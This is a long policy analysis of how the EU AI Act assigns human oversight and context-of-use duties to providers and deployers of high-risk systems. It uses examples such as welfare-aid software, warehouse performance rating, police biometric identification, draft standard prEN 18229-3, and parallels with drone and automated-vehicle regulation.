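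When choosing its measures, the provider must consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, and the presumable context of use. A provider with a standard product has to guess at these, and how well its controls work depends on how accurate the guess is. If it assumes that a caseworker has fifteen minutes for each family but the town allows four, caseworkers won't have time to read the explanation screen that worked well in testing. An auditor can ask the provider for its assumptions in writing and check each one where the system is used.

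### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. A provider should therefore correct the faults it can rather than leave them for a caseworker to catch.

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate. In the European Commission's current text of the article, overseers must be able to:

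- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) adds separate verification by two people, with some exceptions.

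The fourth item alone contains several engineering tasks. A caseworker can disregard a recommendation without help from the software. To override it, the caseworker needs a field for entering a different amount, and the rest of the system has to use that amount. Reversal is harder, because the town must be able to undo what has already happened. If the software sends a refusal letter as soon as it calculates a score, an override ten minutes later comes too late. Boulanin and colleagues describe a related problem in remote control, where a longer delay between a user's decision and its execution gives the user less direct control. The aid vendor can avoid the problem with refusal letters by designing the software to hold each one until a caseworker releases it.

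The item on automation bias requires less of the provider, which has to enable people to remain aware of the tendency. On a literal reading, a warning banner might be enough, even if caseworkers kept accepting wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the split between the provider, which must enable awareness, and the deployer, in whose offices the bias appears. They argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

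Boulanin and colleagues collected this advice from research on human–robot interaction: the interface should suit the operator's experience, help the operator understand the overall context, and show how accurate each piece of information is likely to be. In the aid software, showing likely accuracy could mean that a recommendation based on three months of payslips looks different from one based on a full tax return.

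The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list in Article 14(4), so a provider might argue that a tool that only summarises files needs no reversal function. The phrase can also raise the standard, because Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not apply to Article 14(1), so a provider cannot use it to justify a system that nobody can effectively oversee.

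The provider has to build an oversight measure into the system only "when technically feasible". An expensive measure can still be feasible. The provider is the first to judge feasibility, and an auditor needs to see its reasons. The German electrical engineering association's guidance, VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), places these reasons in the assessment of oversight measures that Annex IV of the Act requires in the provider's technical documentation. If the provider claims there that a measure was infeasible but names no alternative it considered, the auditor should record a gap.

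### What the deployer receives

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. Where relevant, they must also specify the input data and explain how to interpret the output. They must describe the oversight measures under Article 14, including the technical ones. However good the instructions are, the system itself must also be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output.

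Deployers are entitled to less information about the oversight measures than the authorities are. The technical documentation includes an assessment of these measures, but it is for authorities and for the outside bodies that check some systems. Article 13 gives deployers only a description of the measures. The town's manual may therefore describe an override function without mentioning that people in the vendor's tests hardly ever used it. Deployers who want such findings should ask for the assessment in the tender, while the vendor still has a reason to agree.

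### "Either one or both"

Article 14(3) requires "either one or both" of two kinds of oversight measure: those the provider builds into the system, and those it identifies before the sale as appropriate for the deployer to carry out. Taken literally, this would let the aid vendor build in no safeguard and write in the manual that a caseworker must review every recommendation. The software would send its letters even if no one had reviewed the recommendations.

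Other provisions rule out the most extreme version of this. Article 14(1) requires an interface that makes effective oversight possible, and a caseworker cannot override an amount if the software accepts no other. Article 9(5) also requires the provider to reduce risk through design, as far as feasible, before it relies on information. These provisions suggest that the manual is for measures the provider cannot build, such as giving staff enough time. This seems the better interpretation, but no court has tested it, since the duties do not yet apply. It also leaves the provider considerable discretion, since the vendor could build a bare override field and leave the town to provide everything that would make caseworkers use it well.

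Published guidance does not settle how Article 14(3) divides oversight measures between provider and deployer. VDE keeps the choice open by describing measures that the provider builds in or the deployer implements. It adds that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override. That requirement comes from recital 73, which qualifies it with "where appropriate", and a recital can guide interpretation but creates no duty by itself. A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reads Article 14(3) to mean that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer implements them, which leaves almost no room for the option to build a measure in.

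In the grid of duties, a review that works only if a caseworker carries it out is control in use, even if the provider devised it and put it in the manual. The instruction has legal force because deployers must follow the manual, but the town now has to carry out the review. A provider can therefore comply with Article 14 while contributing little control by design.

Boulanin and colleagues, who expect most situations to need all three types of control, would not accept such a division for weapons. They rarely consider a human supervisor a sufficient safeguard and want further protection, whether technical, such as a fail-safe, or organisational, such as spreading a decision over several people. Less protection is sometimes justified for civilian systems, because a town can pay a wrongly refused family afterwards, though this argument is weaker if the family loses its home in the meantime.

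The most basic design requirement in Boulanin and colleagues' weapons report is that users can restrict the weapon's parameters before they use it. Article 14 lacks this requirement. The abilities in Article 14(4) concern a system already running or a single case. An overseer must be able to set the software aside for one family, but Article 14 does not expressly require a setting that excludes all self-employed families or limits the software to renewals. If the vendor built no such setting, a town that wants to narrow the system's use may have to do so by office rule.

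### Limits in the software and sentences in the manual

An auditor can find out how much control the provider has built in by trying to break each rule in a test copy of the system. If the software allows the violation, the rule depends on staff, and the plan should name who follows it and who checks. For the aid software, the difference might look like this:

| Aim | Limit that the software enforces | Sentence in the manual | Test |
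|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides each case | No letter goes out until a caseworker enters a decision | "Staff must review every recommendation." | Try to send a letter without a decision |
| No use on unsuitable cases | The software gives no recommendation for self-employed applicants | "Not suitable for self-employed applicants." | Submit such an application |
| Independent judgement | The recommendation stays hidden until the caseworker records a first view | "Staff should be aware of automation bias." | Compare the times in the log |
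| A safe stop | A button halts the software and returns open cases to staff | "Contact support to suspend the service." | Press it and time the result |

The auditor should also find out who can switch a limit off. If any caseworker can disable the delay on letters in the settings menu, the delay is closer to a default than a limit. If only the vendor can change the delay, the town may have to keep a limit that does not suit its work.

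A limit enforced by software can still fail to produce oversight. Caseworkers who must enter a first view may type the same number every time to open the next screen. The software ensures only that an entry exists, so someone has to read a sample to see whether the entries reflect any thought. Some measures belong in the manual because software cannot enforce them. For example, the vendor cannot program the town to appoint a caseworker who is willing to disagree with the head of department. But the vendor should be able to explain why each measure in the manual is not in the software.

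### The draft European standard

European standards should eventually make Article 14 more specific. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Providers can choose to use these standards to demonstrate compliance. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

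Many guides use an outdated number, EN 18229-1, for the standard on human oversight. The original draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. By May 2026 the committee had divided it, and Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now covers only logging. In July, Luxembourg's official overview, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with all three parts still under development. The committee's risk management draft from May still cites Part 1 under its old title, so an auditor should check the title and date as well as the number.

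DIN, the German standards body, published the human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the German comment period. Following the standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal lists the finished version.

DIN's published contents page shows a draft much closer to engineering practice than the article. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Separate clauses cover how quickly a person has to react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and how to deal with overload. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions.

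Two of its headings bear on the phrase "either one or both" in Article 14(3). One refers to conditions for measures that the deployer implements, and the other to limitations on residual risk. If the final clauses restrict when a provider may pass a measure to the deployer, they could close much of the gap in Article 14(3), at least for providers that choose to follow the standard.

Another clause covers "Testing for automation bias". Such a test has to involve people, but the heading does not specify which. The vendor's employees would not show how the town's caseworkers behave, because they know what the software gets wrong. Nor would paid volunteers, who have no backlog of families waiting for a decision. An auditor should therefore check the final text for who has to take the test, under what workload, and what result counts as a pass.

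If prEN 18229-3 takes the faster route to publication, providers could begin to rely on a first edition with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The standards bodies opened this route in October 2025 through an exceptional measure to speed up work on AI. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version.

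One finished standard, EN 18286, already applies. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its application to 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard mainly helps providers show conformity with Article 17, on quality management. A vendor that advertises compliance with EN 18286 has shown something about how it organises its work, but not that anyone can oversee the aid software.

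### The Spanish guide and tests with real users

AESIA's non-binding guide to human oversight came out of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out the Act's requirements with the authorities. The edition of 10 December 2025 precedes the July 2026 amendments. The agency said it would update the guide once EU lawmakers had approved them, so it is worth checking for a newer edition.

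AESIA's most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment with realistic cases. The deployer runs it with the system's users before the system goes live, and again as training. In one of AESIA's examples, the software proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark it and enter the correct range. In another, a doctor has to catch a wrong insulin dose. The mode is not used in live operation, where a deliberate error could harm someone.

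This is a test with real users, but it is optional. The guide lists the mode among its measures against automation bias but says that a system "may" include it. The guide also sets no pass mark, so a town that wants one has to choose both the mark and the number of planted errors. A small test provides little evidence. If caseworkers catch 20 out of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If they catch 60 out of 60, the upper limit falls to about 5%. The calculation assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones and that caseworkers are no more alert than usual, which is doubtful if they know about the test.

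The guide also asks deployers to run acceptance tests to check that the system supports the Act's requirements. For each case, the system should record its recommendation and the responsible person's final action. An auditor can then calculate how often caseworkers depart from the recommendations and whether that rate drops over time. A low rate may mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking, and planted errors can help distinguish the two.

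AESIA's guide uses "human on the loop" to mean a person who reviews an action afterwards and can reverse it, whereas in the weapons debate the term means a person who supervises the system while it runs. The agency generally recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

Boulanin and colleagues want user trials before deployment, during the acquisition phase, alongside certification and legal review. These trials should show whether users can stay mentally involved in the operation, and how well they understand and trust the system. A forced-error test could serve the same purpose, but AESIA has the deployer run it before live operation, when the town may already have paid for the system. Its guide gives the town no right to a different screen if the caseworkers miss half the errors.

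The Act does not expressly require a trial with the deployer's overseers. But a provider could hardly show that people can "effectively" oversee its system without watching anyone try, and Article 9 allows tests in real-world conditions where appropriate. Real-world tests of risk controls are also optional in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025). A provider could instead verify that measures protect fundamental rights in other ways, including consultation and expert review.

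A buyer can fill the gap by contract. The town could agree to accept the software only if it passes a trial with the town's own caseworkers at their normal workload. The contract would set the pass mark beforehand and require the vendor to change the interface if the trial fails. For a small town, this may be realistic only if several towns buy together.

### Is design the thin layer?

One reason to think so is that most providers assess themselves. Under Article 43, the provider of a system in any Annex III category except biometrics checks its own conformity, without an outside body. The aid vendor therefore judges whether its residual risk is acceptable, whether a safeguard is feasible and whether its interface allows effective oversight, and it has a commercial interest in each answer. A provider of biometric systems may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or the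 Commission's common specifications. Without a finished standard, those providers are more likely to need an outside check, while the aid vendor is left to interpret Article 14 alone.

A more serious weakness is that nobody has defined how well oversight has to work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set clear standards for effective oversight, or for how well an overseer must understand a system's limits. Traditional compliance tests suit these questions poorly, because an inspector can confirm that a stop button exists but not that a tired caseworker will press it. The October 2025 quality management draft defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a provider with modest plans could be fully effective.

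New standards may not supply the missing number. Galisai (2026) argues that general AI standards should define processes and how evidence is structured, while sector profiles should set thresholds and acceptance criteria. This is sensible, since a miss rate that is tolerable for aid applications would be too high for insulin doses. But the general standard on human oversight could then be in force while the aid vendor still had no figure to meet.

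The Act regulates control by design in more detail than any other layer. It sets out a sequence for the provider to follow in reducing risk, lists the abilities that the system must give its overseers, and prescribes the contents of the instructions. These duties bind every provider, whereas several of the deployer's duties are conditional. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require human involvement in automated decisions, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes their rules as less specific than Article 14.

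A provider that assesses itself must still document its tests and its assessment of the oversight measures, and authorities can demand these documents and penalise a provider that falls short. An outside body at the point of sale would add an independent opinion, but it would have no agreed threshold to apply either. The lack of a threshold weakens control in use just as much, because a town has no official figure for how many errors its caseworkers must catch.

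The reply is convincing about how much the provider has to build and document. It is much less convincing about proof that the result works, because the provider may be able to complete its documentation without watching any caseworker use the software. The objection is also stronger where the provider has used Article 14(3) to pass measures to the deployer, since the provider can then meet its detailed duties with a detailed manual and few limits in the software. An auditor can judge how far the objection applies to a particular product by counting how many of the oversight measures still work when staff ignore the manual.

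## Control by context: who limits where, when and on whom a system is used

Before the town's caseworkers start using the aid software, control by context means deciding which offices will have it, whether it will handle new applications or only renewals, and whether it will run all year. The AI Act's rules on these decisions are spread over several articles. Some rules apply to every provider or every deployer of a high-risk system, one applies mainly to public bodies, lenders and insurers, and the strictest apply only to the police.

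Armed forces routinely limit when and where they use autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2021) reports that most of these weapons run in autonomous mode only for short periods and that many are fixed in place. It wants binding rules on how long, over what area, on what scale and in what situations they may operate.

The July 2026 amendments changed little in the AI Act's context rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not change Articles 5(2), 10(4) or 26, and replaces only two paragraphs of Article 27. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks additions in green and deletions in red, so readers can check particular phrases.

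### The setting that the provider describes

For most deployers, the only binding limit on context is the one the provider writes into the intended purpose. Article 26(1) requires every deployer to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system according to its instructions. If the instructions restrict the aid software to families with at least one employed adult, the town may not run it on other families. The town also needs a measure to prevent this, such as a question on the application form that sends those families straight to a caseworker.

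The Act does not say how narrow the purpose has to be. The vendor could write "families with an employed adult in towns of under 50,000 people" or "applicants for social assistance in the EU". A broad purpose lets the vendor sell to more towns but increases its work, because its risk management and data have to cover everything the purpose includes. A narrow purpose takes less work to comply with, but puts the town in breach if it uses the system beyond that purpose. Before signing, a buyer should ask which parts of the described setting the vendor has tested.

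Under Article 10(4), the provider's training, validation and testing datasets must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used, as far as the intended purpose requires. A system trained and tested on data reflecting this setting is presumed to meet this requirement under Article 42(1). For systems built without training, such as hand-written scoring rules, the requirement covers only the test data.

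Article 10(4) can ensure that the data suit a kind of town, but not a particular one. If the vendor sells the software for "German towns" and collects data from thirty of them, it has a good case that it complies. The software may still give poor recommendations in a former mining town where an unusual number of parents live on disability pensions, and the article does not require anyone to check whether it does.

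Article 26(4) requires the deployer, here the town, to make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. The town has control if its caseworkers type in a family's income, but much less if the software takes the figure from a national tax register. The standard is again the purpose that the provider wrote, so the town can comply by entering the kind of data the provider described, without checking whether that description fits its own residents.

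### What the fundamental rights impact assessment covers

Article 27 requires some deployers to examine their own setting before they start using a system: public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Recital 96 mentions education, healthcare, social services and housing as areas in which private bodies may provide public services. The credit rule applies to any type of company, so it also covers a furniture shop that uses AI to score its customers before selling on instalments.

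Article 27 has wide exemptions. It excludes critical infrastructure, such as systems that manage road traffic or the water supply. It also applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, so a public hospital needs no assessment for a diagnostic device that is high-risk because it is a medical product. All other private deployers are exempt, regardless of their size or how many people their systems affect.

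The European Commission's text of the article lists six items. For the town's aid software, they might look like this:

| Item in Article 27(1) | What the town might write | What the item does not require |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the deployer will use the system | Caseworkers see a recommendation after checking a family's documents | Showing that the process suits the system |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | October to March, every working day | A maximum |
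| (c) Categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Low-income families, many of them single parents or recent arrivals | Leaving out a group for which there is no evidence |
| (d) Specific risks of harm to them | Too little aid for self-employed families | A level of risk at which the town may not start |
| (e) How the deployer will implement human oversight | Two trained caseworkers in each office | A test of whether they catch errors |
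| (f) Measures if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | Recalculate, pay the arrears, and refer complaints to the deputy head | Measures to prevent the harm beforehand |

The assessment has separate items for time and people but none for place, although item (c) refers to the "specific context" of use. A town could complete the assessment without saying which of its offices will use the software. An auditor should still ask which offices, because those in different districts may serve very different families.

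The assessment applies to the first use. After that, the deployer must update the information only if it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed, so a town that does not look for changes will rarely have to update anything.

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has made. This saves small towns much work, but fifty towns could adopt the vendor's ready-made document, which describes the vendor's typical customer. Item (c) is the hardest to copy from the vendor, who does not know who applies for aid in a particular town, so an auditor with time to check only one item should check that one.

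The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results, but does not have to wait for approval. Public authorities, unlike private lenders and insurers, must also register their use of a system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26(8), public authorities may not use a system that its provider has failed to register.

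Several critics find the procedure weak. The Spanish consumer federation CECU, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), objects to its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for affected people to take an active part. Recital 96 only suggests involving them. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that the effects of AI can reach beyond the 23 rights the Act identifies. For control by context, participation probably matters more than the number of rights. Families who have applied for aid know, for example, that seasonal workers have no payslips in winter, which the vendor and the head of department may not have considered.

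### A template and a fine that deployers cannot yet look up

The notification must include a completed questionnaire, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must supply the template for it. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* announced guidelines with a template for 2026. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint written while the deadline was still August 2026, reported that no template existed. The main duty now starts in December 2027, so a deployer has time to wait for the official form and should check for it before designing its own.

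Two unofficial models can help with a first draft. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil-society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire for public authorities. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) sets out the key elements of a model template. Neither can replace the AI Office's form in the notification.

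The Act sets no specific penalty for skipping the Article 27 assessment. Article 99(4) provides for fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, but only for breaches of the duties it lists. Article 27 is not in the consolidated list in EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties* or the older version in Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*. The consolidated list does include the deployer's duties under Article 26, and the July 2026 amendments added only an item on Article 25.

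A lender that ignores an instruction not to score students can therefore face a fine with a ceiling set by EU law. If the same lender never assesses its own setting, the penalty depends on national law. Article 99(1) requires each member state to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the lender can still be penalised, but the penalty may differ between countries. Member states also decide how far their authorities can fine public bodies, which are the main group that must make this assessment.

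Article 75c of the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, creates one exception by allowing the AI Office to impose fines under Article 99(4) for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed". The exception covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. According to Recital 31 of the amending regulation, other deployers remain under national supervision. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system from an outside vendor would not normally fall under the exception.

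### Time, place and persons in the police rules

The Act directly limits the settings in which police may use biometric identification. Article 5 bans live remote identification in public places for law enforcement, except for three aims: finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects of listed serious crimes. Even for these aims, police may use a system only if national law allows it.

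Under Article 5(2), the police may also use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. They must weigh the harm that would occur without the system against the consequences of its use for everyone concerned, and observe the limits in national law on time, place and persons. Before using it, they must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system, although in urgent cases they can register it afterwards.

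A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use beforehand. In an urgent case the police may start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. Under Article 5(3), the authority may authorise only a use limited to what is strictly necessary in duration, area and persons. Somebody outside the police therefore examines the setting of each operation. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, so the police already need an assessment under Article 27, even though Article 27 does not otherwise apply until December 2027 and its template has yet to be issued.

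Article 26(10) covers identification after the event, for example from recorded footage, when police search for a particular suspect or convicted person. The police must obtain authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the use. Each use must be strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence, and untargeted searches are forbidden. The police must document each use in the case file and report annually to the supervisory authorities.

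These rules are looser than those for live identification. Article 26(10) requires a search to be linked to an offence but sets no express limit on the period or area the footage covers. It also exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence, so an officer trying to identify a suspect from a shop's camera footage may not need authorisation. Member states may pass stricter laws.

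### What other deployers may leave undone

A logistics company might use software to rate its warehouse staff's performance, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. It might start with permanent day staff at a modern site and, a year later, extend the software to agency workers on the night shift in an older building, where the aisles are longer and the scanners often fail. If the vendor's instructions describe the purpose as "evaluating warehouse staff", both uses fall within it.

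The AI Act does not require the company to assess the night shift before the extension. Article 27 does not apply to the company, and Article 26 does not impose a general duty on deployers to examine the setting in which they use a system. Of the duties that apply to all deployers, only the AI literacy duty in Article 4 expressly refers to the context and the people on whom they use a system, and it concerns staff training. Lawmakers weakened that duty in July 2026, so deployers must now "take measures to support" literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

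The company also does not have to narrow the setting. It must stay within the instructions, but these allow use in any warehouse at any hour. If the company chose to rate only people who had worked there for three months, so that newcomers could learn the layout, that limit would be voluntary.

The change of setting does not by itself oblige the company to stop using the software either. Under Article 26(5), the company must suspend use only if it has reason to believe that the system may present a risk, so somebody first has to notice the risk. The company would breach Article 26(1) if it moved the software to a use outside the instructions, such as rating lorry drivers, but not if the new use fell within a broadly worded purpose.

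Recital 93 makes this gap hard to justify. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 93*, deployers are "best placed to understand" how people will use a system in practice, and can identify significant risks that the provider did not foresee because they know more about the context and the people likely to be affected, including vulnerable groups. This reasoning applies to the logistics company as much as to the town, but Article 27 imposes a corresponding duty on only some deployers.

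The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 was wider than Article 27. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems, except those in critical infrastructure, to carry out an assessment that included the geographic and temporal scope of the use. A deployer that could not find a plan to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. Negotiators dropped both the general duty to assess and the duty to refrain, so the narrow scope of Article 27 was deliberate.

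The transitional rule widens the gap. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, one unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore buy a rating tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 and have none of the duties in Article 26. Moving the tool to the night shift would not end the exemption, because only a significant design change does that. The exemption expires only for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

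### How far other laws fill the gap

Data protection law addresses much of this criticism. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. Such processing includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, if it leads to decisions that significantly affect them. The logistics company would almost certainly need such an assessment, as would most employers that use AI to rank applicants.

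In some respects the GDPR is stricter than Article 27. The organisation must judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which may lead it to collect less data or evaluate fewer people. It must review the assessment at least when the risk changes. If a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before processing starts, and the authority can forbid the processing. The GDPR also sets a specific maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 35.

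Article 26(9) of the AI Act links the Act to the GDPR by requiring deployers to use the provider's instructions when they carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (Liebermann, 2026) describes a draft template that the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, published in April 2026. The template has fixed fields for the main elements of Article 35 of the GDPR, which may make these assessments more uniform.

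But a data protection assessment covers the processing of personal data, and whether the system suits its setting is only part of that. A careful company would ask whether broken scanners make night staff look slow, but Article 35 does not expressly require it to test this, or to say how often it will use the ratings and who will oversee them. The law firm activeMind.legal explains that a data protection assessment can satisfy parts of Article 27 but not all of it. The company also normally keeps the assessment internal. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents created under the AI Act, but a private employer has no Article 27 assessment to hand over.

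Employment law can set firmer limits, at least for existing staff. Article 26(7) of the AI Act only requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. In Germany, however, a works council has a right of co-determination over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. It could refuse the rating software until the company agreed to exclude agency staff, or to switch the software off when scanners fail. This is full control by context, because people who know the warehouse decide where the software may run. Such control depends on having a works council, which many small firms lack.

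Under EU law on platform work, which member states had to transpose by 2 December 2026, platforms for delivery riders and similar workers may not use automated systems to collect personal data while a person is neither working nor offering to work. At least every two years, the platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated systems with workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must, where necessary, change the system or stop using it. These rules do not cover a warehouse with ordinary employees.

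Sector-specific rules tend to cover one part of the context in which a system is used. The new Consumer Credit Directive, for instance, bars lenders from using data from social networks to assess creditworthiness. This restricts the input data but does not require lenders to check whether a model built on data from salaried customers also works for students.

Under these laws combined, few private deployers can lawfully introduce a high-risk system without assessing its effects at all. The criticism of the AI Act therefore has to be the narrower one that a private deployer may have to assess its data processing but has no general duty to define the setting in which its system is fit for use and to keep the system within it.

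Another reply is that if every deployer had to complete an Article 27 assessment as well as a data protection assessment, a firm with twenty employees might pay a consultant to write the same facts into two forms. This was a reasonable worry under the original Article 27(4), under which the new assessment was to "complement" the existing one. Since July 2026, deployers may cross-refer to the data protection assessment or copy the relevant parts, and the AI Office's template must allow for this. The logistics company would mainly have to add the period and frequency of use, the oversight arrangements and the measures for when something goes wrong. Duplication is now a weaker reason to exempt private employers, although lawmakers did not extend the duty to anyone new when they reduced its cost.

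A more serious doubt is that an extension might not achieve much. As the table of its items shows, Article 27 requires a deployer to describe the setting in which it uses a system, but doesn't require it to limit that setting. The company could report that it rates night staff on unreliable scanners, list the risk of unfair ratings, name a complaints officer and continue as before. EU rules for drones and automated vehicles better show what is missing.

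### Drones: permission for a particular operation

EU drone law regulates the product and its use separately. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945 sets rules for how manufacturers build drones, and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947 governs where and how operators fly them. An operator is roughly what the AI Act calls a deployer, but has a much larger role in controlling the context of use.

The rules divide flights into three categories by risk. In the "open" category, an operator needs no permission for a flight if the drone weighs less than 25 kg, stays within sight and below 120 metres, and keeps away from crowds. The "certified" category covers the most dangerous operations, such as carrying passengers, and works much like ordinary aviation. Most flights that go beyond the open limits fall into the "specific" category, which has the closest parallel to a high-risk AI system:

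1. The operator describes the operation, including the area, the people it will fly over, the terrain and the airspace.
2. It identifies the risks on the ground and in the air, and proposes measures to reduce them.
3. The national authority checks whether these measures are sufficient. If they are, it issues an authorisation that states the scope and conditions of the operation.
4. If the operation changes significantly, the operator has to apply for an updated authorisation.

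A drone operator authorised in one member state who wants to fly in another must name the new location and adapt its measures to the local airspace, terrain, population and climate. The authority there must confirm that the adapted measures are satisfactory. The same drone and pilot therefore need a new check when the location changes. Under the AI Act, the logistics company could move its rating software from Antwerp to Naples without a new check.

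Member states can also restrict or ban drone flights in certain geographical zones for reasons of safety, security, privacy or the environment. Operators must respect these zones however safe their drones are. Article 5(2) of the AI Act provides for similar limits on live facial recognition, set by national law, but the Act has no equivalent for recruitment, credit or benefits.

### Automated vehicles: a setting with edges

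Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It relies on the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as road type, area, time of day and weather. A shuttle's domain might be dry roads in one district, in daylight, at up to 40 km/h.

The manufacturer must define the domain, and the approval process examines how the vehicle behaves at the domain's limits. The system must recognise when the conditions no longer hold, for example in fog, and bring the vehicle to a safe state if it cannot continue. The manufacturer exercises control by design when it fixes the domain in the software. Choosing routes within that domain is control by context, and the regulation leaves that choice largely to member states. Germany, for instance, requires a regional authority to approve the area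 in which a driverless vehicle operates.

The intended purpose in the AI Act resembles an operational design domain but differs in two ways that matter for control. The purpose can be as vague as "evaluating warehouse staff", whereas a domain has to be specific enough to test. The Act also does not expressly require a high-risk system to detect use outside its purpose, so the aid software may keep recommending amounts for self-employed families after the vendor has written that it is unsuitable for them.

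Regulators can also restrict where a product is used after it is in service. Suppose a company's driverless cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but several of them drive into closed construction zones on freeways. The regulator could bar the cars from freeways and still allow them on other roads.

A good average across all roads does not show that the cars can handle a closed freeway. The ban would address that failure while still letting passengers use the cars in the city.

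An authority in the EU could do something comparable with a high-risk AI system. Articles 79 and 82 of the AI Act allow it to order corrective measures when a system presents a risk, in some cases even if the system complies with the Act, and it can address the order to a deployer. The authority might tell the logistics company to stop rating the night shift. But it would first have to learn about the problem, and a private employer does not routinely report where it uses its software. A drop in agency workers' shifts is also harder to notice than driverless cars entering a closed freeway.

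### What a deployer can borrow

The comparison with drones and cars has limits. A falling drone harms whoever is underneath, so a map and a population count describe much of the risk. The risk from rating software depends more on who the workers are and what the company does with the scores. Requiring every employer to get prior authorisation would also overwhelm the authorities, and an official probably could not judge a night shift better than the people who run it.

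Drone law avoids part of this problem by requiring little for simple flights. It also has standard scenarios, in which an operator declares that it will follow published conditions instead of waiting for individual authorisation. A similar scheme could work for AI. A vendor could publish a standard setting in which it has tested its product, and a deployer that stays within that setting would only have to declare this. To use the product outside it, a deployer would carry out its own assessment. The AI Act does not provide for such a scheme, but a company can adopt one internally.

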